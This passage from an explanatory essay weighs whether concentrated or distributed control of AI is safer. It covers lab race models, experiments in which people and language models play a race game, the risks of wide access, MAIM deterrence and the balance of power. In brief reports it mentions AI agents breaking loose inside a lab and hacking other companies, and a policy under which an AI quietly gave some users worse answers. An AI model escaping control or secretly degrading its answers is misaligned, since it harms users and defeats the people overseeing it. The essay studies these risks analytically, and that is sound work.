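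Requiring more safety research helps, but the labs offset part of the benefit by moving faster. If all three had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety research, they would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety research would lower that chance to 4%. For this reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race.

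### Why sharing every finding would end the race

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If all three labs immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would build on the same knowledge and reach the end of takeoff together. A lab that did more research would bring that date forward for its rivals as much as for itself, so it could not improve its odds of winning the prize.

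Openness would also make each lab take full account of the hazard. When three labs work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up. When they share everything, its extra research has a third of the effect that all three would have on both the arrival date and the hazard. It therefore faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the three labs deciding together, and chooses the same pace without a rule requiring it.

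This is an argument for the part of the *AI 2040* plan that makes all AI research public. It also shows that the number of developers matters less than whether they can get ahead of one another. Dozens of labs that shared all their research immediately would have less reason to hurry than three labs that kept theirs secret.

In practice, openness falls well short of this. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, and a lab that keeps some research private has a lead that nobody can copy. Each lab would gain by holding something back, so someone would have to check that they all published. Gan also leaves out that findings would reach foreign rivals. Even with shared knowledge, the labs would not be equal, because a lab with more chips could use the same findings sooner.

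Releasing a model's weights shares even less, because it does not give others everything they need to build the next model. The best open models also trail the best closed ones, so releasing them does little to stop the leading companies from racing one another.

### When two firms hold back without a rule

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout takeoff, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A safety threshold represents progress in alignment research or society's preparations. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it could then end both firms' profits at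 any moment.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race if the hazard is low. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of a firm's own capability raises the growth of its profits by 2, each unit of its rival's lowers it by 1, and the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time than if both keep pace with the threshold. When the hazard rate above the threshold is less than 0.5, the extra growth is worth more to them than the added safety, so they race. A firm that keeps pace with the threshold while its rival races gives up growth of 1, which is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm does best to do what its rival does.

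The intermediate case is the most hopeful for distributed control, because two selfish firms could avoid a race without any authority over them. But both have to know where the threshold is and start close enough to it. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Each firm also has to notice quickly when the other speeds up. A firm that can hide its best models builds a larger lead before its rival reacts, and Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of hazard, firms cannot sustain restraint if this delay is too long. Such delays are real, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was withholding a model. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what they later learn. Information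 about rivals is therefore more likely to help when companies can still change course, and to do harm in a final sprint.

Other models differ on whether fear of a disaster can stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are already racing to deploy AGI. The loser gets almost nothing, and a disaster ruins both players, whoever causes it. A player who waits is therefore as exposed to a disaster caused by its rival as it would be to one it caused itself. Because the harm from a disaster is the same whether a player deploys or waits, it cancels out of the decision, and even a much worse disaster would not make either player wait.

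*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about two states choosing between racing and pausing. In its model, each state does better to pause once it thinks losing control would be bad enough, and racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level.

The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If the rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, restraint achieves nothing, as in Tan's model. If restraint removes part of the danger or persuades the rival to stop, the prospect of a worse disaster gives a developer more reason to hold back. Tan recommends sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause. The prize also appears to matter a great deal, since in Gan's figures the risk falls from 75% to 12% when speed no longer helps a lab win it.

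### Experiments with people and language models

All these results depend on how the players would behave, which experiments can partly test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

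The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong even at 90%. In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each score 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe, they would each average about 7 points.

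The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' advance predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The other findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that people tended to copy their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In rounds after both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other.

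We can learn little from the experiment about how many companies should develop AI. Every player had one rival, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful with none or less careful with four. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen them for the money rather than to win. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. A company's board also has more time, more advice and more at stake than the players, who were playing for £2.

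Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for human players. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of players.

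These rates may reflect the instructions more than how a race works. When the researchers described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, some models went from almost never choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies, and they do not show that competition is harmless.

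### Can competition reward safety?

Safety may also help a developer compete, though most of these models treat it only as a handicap in the race. Customers want AI that does what they ask and does not leak their data or damage their systems. A company known for careful work might therefore win business from its rivals, who would then have to improve, creating a race to the top. A monopolist would have less reason to improve.

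A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows that, to eliminate the risk of disaster, customers' preference for safe products would have to make up for much, but not all, of the ground a team loses by taking precautions. Suppose it makes up for a fraction b of that ground. The team's score becomes its capability minus (1 − b)s, and the equilibrium safety level becomes µ/(en(1 − b)). With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20% if b is 0.5, and to zero if b is 0.6.

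None of the models or experiments measures how large b is for AI companies. Some evidence suggests that caution can spread. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a lot, the others slow down somewhat, but this follows from his assumptions, not from observations of real companies.

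The evidence from companies' conduct is mixed. OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had close rivals, but Anthropic's limits on military use led the Department of War to blacklist the company. That dispute was about how a customer could use AI rather than how carefully a company built it, but it shows that a powerful buyer may count a supplier's restrictions against it.

Customers are most likely to reward safety when they can see failures and are directly harmed by them. They notice if an AI system deletes their files, and they can move to a competitor. They are much less able to tell whether a system would try to escape human control once it became more capable, and most of the harm would fall on other people. During takeoff, a lab might also keep its best models for its own research. Those models would have no customers to reward the lab for making them safe.

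## How wide access affects the danger of misuse

Even if a few careful companies built all the powerful AI, they would still have to decide who else could use it. Each person or organisation they gave access to might cause a catastrophe, through malice or by mistake, but could also help defend against one. The debate over wide access is mostly about which of these effects is larger.

### The arithmetic of many holders

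Suppose N people or organisations hold powerful AI, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1% with a thousand holders and 63% with a million.

In reality, a few holders probably account for most of the danger. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the penalty. At one in a million, a service with 100 million users might have about a hundred such people. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one would succeed would again be 63%. If safeguards cut each person's chance to one in ten thousand, that risk would fall to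 1%.

The chance p that a given holder misuses a model depends heavily on the kind of access they have. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses these controls once it releases the weights. Even on a company's own service, a trick that gets round a safeguard works for everyone who learns it, so the holders' chances of misuse are not really independent.

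The formula also leaves out defence. Going from a thousand holders to a million multiplies the number of potential attackers by a thousand. For the risk to stay the same, the extra defences would have to stop 99.9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That would be hard, although a few large organisations could do much of the defending for everyone.

Having few holders doesn't guarantee that each one has a small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe. A single controller with a 1% yearly chance of seizing power is as dangerous, on this measure, as 10,000 holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers' own systems can also do damage that stricter rules for customers would not prevent. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that AI agents broke loose inside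 OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many holders can lead to harm even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. In an example from Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, four people out of five decide that a technology is too dangerous to release, and the fifth releases it anyway. The most optimistic member decides for all of them, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

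Releasing a model's weights is a step of this kind. Suppose several developers have equally capable models, and releasing any one of them would have an overall effect of −1 on some scale of public benefit. Each developer estimates the effect with a normally distributed random error (standard deviation 1) and releases its model if the estimate is above zero. The table shows how often at least one developer would release its model. It also shows how often this would happen if they all required an estimate above 1, both for this harmful release and for a beneficial one with an effect of +1.

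| Developers | Harmful release, estimate above 0 is enough | Harmful release, estimate must exceed 1 | Beneficial release, estimate must exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | almost 100% |

With five developers, the stricter standard prevents most harmful releases and very few good ones, but a lone developer that adopted it would miss half the good ones. More caution therefore makes sense when many others could take the same step. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Joint approval is one way to apply it, though a committee can block good decisions too.

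*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. Similarly, a developer could treat its rivals' decisions to hold back similar models as evidence that releasing its own would be a mistake.

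Others doubt that people need this advice. Freitas-Groff suggests that people may already conform by instinct, perhaps by about the right amount, so that conforming more on purpose would be too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Acting alone can be valuable, as when one engineer reveals that a company is hiding a dangerous flaw. If the engineer is wrong, the false alarm can be corrected later. The case for conformity is strongest for steps that can't be undone, such as releasing a model for download, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copies.

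### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse applies even if everyone means well, while Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about the danger when some people do not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because humanity cannot undo an invention.

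His main example is nuclear weapons. They require materials that are very hard to produce, so only nine states have them. If anyone could have made one from household materials, a tiny share of the population could have destroyed many cities. Banning the research would eventually have failed, because someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15%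 of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Threats of punishment would not stop the few people willing to accept any consequence. Bostrom argues that the only general protection against a weapon anyone could make would be policing that catches attackers before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since a worldwide pandemic could start in one that refused.

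Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such surveillance because, he says, people know them well. But those dangers matter a great deal to the question of who should control AI. Whoever ran the Panopticon would know what every opponent was planning, so a system built to stop lone attackers would also be very useful for seizing power.

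He also describes narrower measures that would protect against some threats. One is to have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, so laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines. Offering AI as a monitored service is a similar compromise, since many people can use the model without being able to change it. But it leaves the provider with a lot of power over the users.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

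Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to make the world less vulnerable without putting it under surveillance. In late 2023, he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his review of the idea's first year, Buterin (2025) says he wants to speed up technology in general, but favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He also favours technologies that distribute power widely, rather than those that let a small elite decide what is right for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

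In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) responds to a scenario in which superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install air filters and sensors in buildings.

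Buterin estimates that better air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says such a reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, though for measles this is true only near the top of the range. In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so a tenfold reduction would still leave more than one new infection per case, and the disease would keep spreading. A designed disease might spread faster than measles or get round one of these measures, and all the figures assume that nearly everyone uses the measures.

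Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. He accepts that an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would find many flaws, but argues that if everyone had one, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. He acknowledges that many experts are less hopeful. He suggests protecting people from extremely persuasive AI by giving them their own AI, which would run on their devices, serve their interests and warn them of manipulation.

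Buterin thinks defence is hopeless mainly in a world where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Restricting AI to a trusted leader could therefore create the helplessness that seems to justify the restriction. He would still like to slow the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, and he rejects the idea that speeding up frontier AI is good as long as it is open source.

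He also concedes that an attack might still kill a great many people despite his defences. But a good chance that the attack would at least partly fail could deter a powerful AI that had much to lose. Deterrence works less well against the people Bostrom worries about, because they do not mind losing everything, so the defences would have to actually stop their attacks.

### Naam and Konwinski on concentrated power

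Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist whose family left Egypt's dictatorship when he was three, puts more weight on the danger of concentrated control. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, a November interview, Naam (2026) argues that wide access to AI is the best way to let defenders secure their own systems. He thinks competition among several companies with closed models is much safer than a single laboratory, and that open weights add further protection. He would like developers to use one another's AI to check their own. He says that every technology has caused damage, and that the measures proposed to prevent misuse could lead to totalitarian rule.

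In an essay that July, Naam argued that the burden of proof lies with those who want one trusted AI to keep the world safe. He wrote that plural societies have proved resilient and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He expected accidents and malicious use in a plural world but thought such a world would be better overall. A reader replied that diversity is not always good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

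History is good evidence about tyranny but weaker evidence about black balls. Any civilisation that can look back on its past has avoided destroying itself, whether it was safe or just lucky. It is also hard to know what, short of a disaster, would count as the "extremely strong evidence" Naam asks for.

In November, he said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. If "by itself" means without a human attacker, this test would cover AI takeover but not misuse. It would leave out a model that could never cause a disaster alone but might help one person in a million to cause one.

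Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts more of the case for caution. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he wrote that AI could help people develop biological weapons, and he rejected openness at all costs. He objects that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier. Anthropic, for instance, had a policy that let its AI quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. It dropped the policy after researchers criticized it, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

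He proposes that governments, philanthropists and companies pay for a research commons where scientists could work with the best models and enough computing power without joining a private laboratory. He compares this to medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

The commons would require far less access than Naam wants. Suppose it admitted 10,000 researchers, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk would be about 1% a year, compared with 63% for a million people with the same individual risk. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe is still high, but the commons could check its members and monitor how they used the models, and members might find flaws that a company's own staff had missed. Most of the benefit Konwinski describes comes from letting in independent experts. Publishing the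 weights would add some defenders, but it would also give access to everyone the commons would have turned away.

### Seth Herd and cousin_it on access

In 2026, the AI alignment writer Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it debated who should control AI that does what its holder wants. Both would rather nobody built such AI yet. If somebody does, Herd would prefer very few holders, partly because he expects a ruler whose power is secure to treat people well.

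Herd's case against wide access does not depend on that expectation. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, so many owners can hold one another in check. AI that can invent weapons and build better AI is more like "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Whoever used it most ruthlessly might win before others could respond. To preserve a balance, people would need AI strong enough to restrain the leaders but too weak to take over, which he thinks is hard to achieve.

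Herd's argument is strongest in a fast takeoff, because the same lag matters more. Suppose the defenders are always six months behind the attackers, capability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Although the defenders keep improving, they have 71% of the attackers' capability after a year, 50% after 18 months, 35% after 21 months, and 21% six weeks after that.

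cousin_it replies that the power to threaten the whole world is a moving target, because the world's defences advance too. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and a government's AI could stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons would be easier for large organisations to detect. Ordinary people would use their own AI mainly to look after themselves and to resist power on a small scale. cousin_it thinks that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well, and points out that famines that killed many millions in India under British rule stopped after independence.

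This defence relies on powerful organisations to stop the worst attacks, as well as on equally armed individuals. Herd objects that an organisation strong enough to stop those attacks could probably also dominate everyone else. If he is right, wide access to weaker AI would do little to restrain whoever has the strongest AI. It might still make oppression harder, as cousin_it hopes, but less so if the oppressor didn't need human support.

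Herd and cousin_it disagree less than it first appears. Herd thinks the next generation of open models might improve the odds of a good outcome, and he would like to spread power widely until AI can threaten humanity's survival. The practical question is when that will be, and their answers may be similar.

### Does defence have to win everywhere?

One reader described cousin_it's position as a bet that defence will have the advantage against every existential threat that technology ever gives small groups. Herd agreed that this put the problem well. cousin_it conceded that somebody might find a weapon with no defence, but thought stronger AI elsewhere might discover it first, and considered the danger from overlords much more certain.

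If any one of several kinds of attack could devastate civilisation, defence has to keep up with all of them. Suppose there were ten such kinds, and defence had a 95% chance of keeping up with each, independently of the others. The chance that it kept up with all ten would be only 60%. With twenty kinds, it would be 36%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since better AI or better government would help against many kinds of attack at once, and that would raise the chance of keeping up with all of them.

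Defence against misuse can let some attacks through, as long as the damage stays low enough for civilisation to recover. It also has to be ready in time. People dealt with smog and the hole in the ozone layer after the harm had begun, which worked because neither problem destroyed the society that had to solve it. A fast pandemic might leave no time to develop defences after it starts.

So the case for unrestricted access seems to require that defence hold up against every threat on that scale. The case for wide but limited access requires less, because if defence keeps up in software but not in biology, developers could share coding tools freely and restrict help with dangerous biology. This only works if developers can keep the skills they share separate from those they withhold. A model capable of original research might work out what its developers left out of its training, and anyone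 who held the weights could help it do so.

### How much time defenders have

Defenders can prepare during the months it takes open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones. For hacking, Barry put this lag at six to seven months. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it. New vaccines take months and better ventilation takes years, so a lag long enough for computer security may be much too short for biology.

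Open models already have some dangerous abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that researchers built a prototype computer virus that uses open-weight models to spread and sustain itself. No company could stop such a program by closing an account. The experiment shows that the threat is possible, but not how much damage a real attack would do against prepared defenders.

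Anthropic has tried to use the time before others catch up. By March 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, it had stumbled on the hacking ability of a nation state in its model Mythos. In April, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access so they could find and fix flaws first. If open models caught up with Mythos in six to seven months, the lag Barry measured, the defenders had until about September or October.

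Through such a programme, the makers of widely used software can protect millions of people who never use the model. Its benefit depends on how many flaws they repair and how many users install the repairs before attackers have similar tools. Hospitals and small firms often update slowly. A published repair also draws attention to the flaw, so those slowest to install it may for a while be in more danger than before it was published.

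Early access also leaves those without it unable to use the model to test their own systems, which is Naam's objection to restricting AI. They have to trust that the developer chose its partners for their importance to public safety and not for their value as customers. Finding flaws before anyone else is useful for attack as well as defence, so for those months the developer and its partners have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A developer could reduce these problems by admitting more defenders every few weeks and letting outsiders see how it chose them, but each new group would make a leak more likely.

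## When several powerful holders check one another

Supporters of distributed control expect that once several actors have AI of comparable strength, they will restrain one another, because any actor that tries to dominate the rest will meet resistance. International relations scholars call this a balance of power. With powerful AI, it would depend on whether rivals could see what each holder was doing, respond in time, and lose less by responding than by waiting.

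### How a balance of power would work

Suppose one holder, the leader, considers a bid for dominance, such as having AI do all its AI research and using the results to build new weapons. A rival notices and thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader will come to dominate it. If acting would halve that chance, the rival should act as long as the expected harm from acting, including the risk of war, is less than 15% of what it would lose under the leader's rule.

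The leader also weighs its chances. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival notices in time, an 80% chance that it then acts, and an 80% chance that its action works. The bid then fails 51% of the time. If the leader would gain 100 from success and lose 20 in wasted investment from failure, the chance of failure would have to be at least 83% to deter it, so the rivals do not. If they would also attack its economy or armed forces, and it would lose 200 from failure, a 33% chance would be enough. When the potential gain is very large, rivals may have to threaten much more than the project itself.

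Companies can't respond as strongly as states can. A company can warn the government, publish what it knows or refuse to sell computing power to a rival, but it can't lawfully sabotage another company's data centre. A balance between companies in one country therefore needs a government that will act on their warnings and is not part of the plot. Most of the literature is about states, because they can use force and have no authority above them.

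### Secrecy, speed and striking first

Governments can use spies and satellites to count data centres and estimate how many chips a country has, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than American frontier models cost, and senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them.

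Misjudging a rival's AI progress is dangerous in either direction. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and took this for a bid for superintelligence, it might attack without cause. If it missed a new kind of model, it might respond too late. Spying to check on a rival can also look like spying to steal its methods, and may well serve both purposes.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI strength the way they count planes or missiles. Two states might each believe they would win a war, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

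A fast takeoff leaves less time to respond. If a government needs three months to detect a project, agree on what to do and do it, it can interfere with a takeoff that lasts two years but not with one that lasts six weeks. A very slow takeoff might never give anyone a decisive lead, so there would be less to deter. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that a takeoff of months to years would probably give China time to notice an American bid and act. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

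Some weapons favour whoever strikes first. If AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through, a state that waited might lose its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis. Arnold describes how each side could come to expect the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so be tempted to attack first.

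### The fear of being overtaken

A balance of power is most dangerous when it seems about to change. States that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars while they still had a chance of winning. AI could make this fear more common, because in a fast takeoff a state that is level with its rivals today could be too far behind to catch up a year later.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that fear of superintelligence alone would start a war soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. It is hard to imagine two nuclear powers, the United States and China, going to war over what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible takeoff in a rival's laboratories might persuade a government to take a similar risk. A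 large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

They see three dangers in an American race to stay ahead. It might lead to war, a rival might overtake the United States anyway, and people might lose control of AI altogether. They think the last is the danger policymakers most need to recognise. They argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but that a declared American race could change that. To avoid a preventive attack, a state has to convince its rivals that it is not about to dominate them, which is difficult if its president says that whoever wins AI wins everything.

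The Cold War is only partly reassuring. No smaller war of that period grew into a war between the great powers, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, and says the risk was always high. The superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and recognised the same nuclear red lines. AI that fights or advises at machine speed could leave less time to decide, and no equivalent red lines exist yet for AI.

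### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to make a balance of power between states more stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Under their system, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance or to escape human control. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, with bombing data centres as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help.

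The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would stop the dangerous project before it was finished rather than rely on retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is feasible because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

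Critics reply that nobody can say exactly when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in small steps. It could let AI do 60% of its AI research, then 70%, then 80%, without any one increase seeming worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think AI companies' reliance on coding agents may already show the early stages of this.

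Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. States could also make their limits clearer through talks, or through small acts of sabotage as warnings. This would work better with a cautious rival than with one that mistook a warning for the start of a war.

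Detection is a harder problem. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that the proposal is partly circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but at a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying they already do and add inspections over time, which could lead to treaties with verification.

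Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither ever stopped the other. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

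Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful too. A state that expects sabotage must spend money and time on protection, and it may choose less provocative methods. If it protects its project and refuses all talks, its rivals learn how determined it is and can consider stronger measures. But this brings back the problem in the earlier example, where a leader with much to gain could be deterred only by a threat to more than its AI.

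Those stronger measures could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that without agreed rules states would attack one another's projects anyway, with less warning. They are probably right that states would be tempted to attack with or without their proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but holds they are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

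Delaney has tried to quantify the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are personal judgments, and he notes that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Still, American planners can't ignore a 25% chance, even though it is too low for other countries to rely on.

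Others would rather make attacks less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. Such resilience is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable enough to reassure rivals that they could still stop them.

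All these schemes are easier with few holders. Two states have only each other to watch. If each of twelve holders had to watch the other eleven, there would be 132 monitoring tasks, and a secret project could be hidden in more places. Arnold already counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States. More holders mean more potential defenders against a bid for dominance, but also more bids to detect and more chances of a false alarm.

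### Would AI systems police one another?

Some people hope that AI systems will check one another. They argue that if many developers build AI, and one system tries to deceive or escape, other systems that are just as capable and don't share its aims will catch it.

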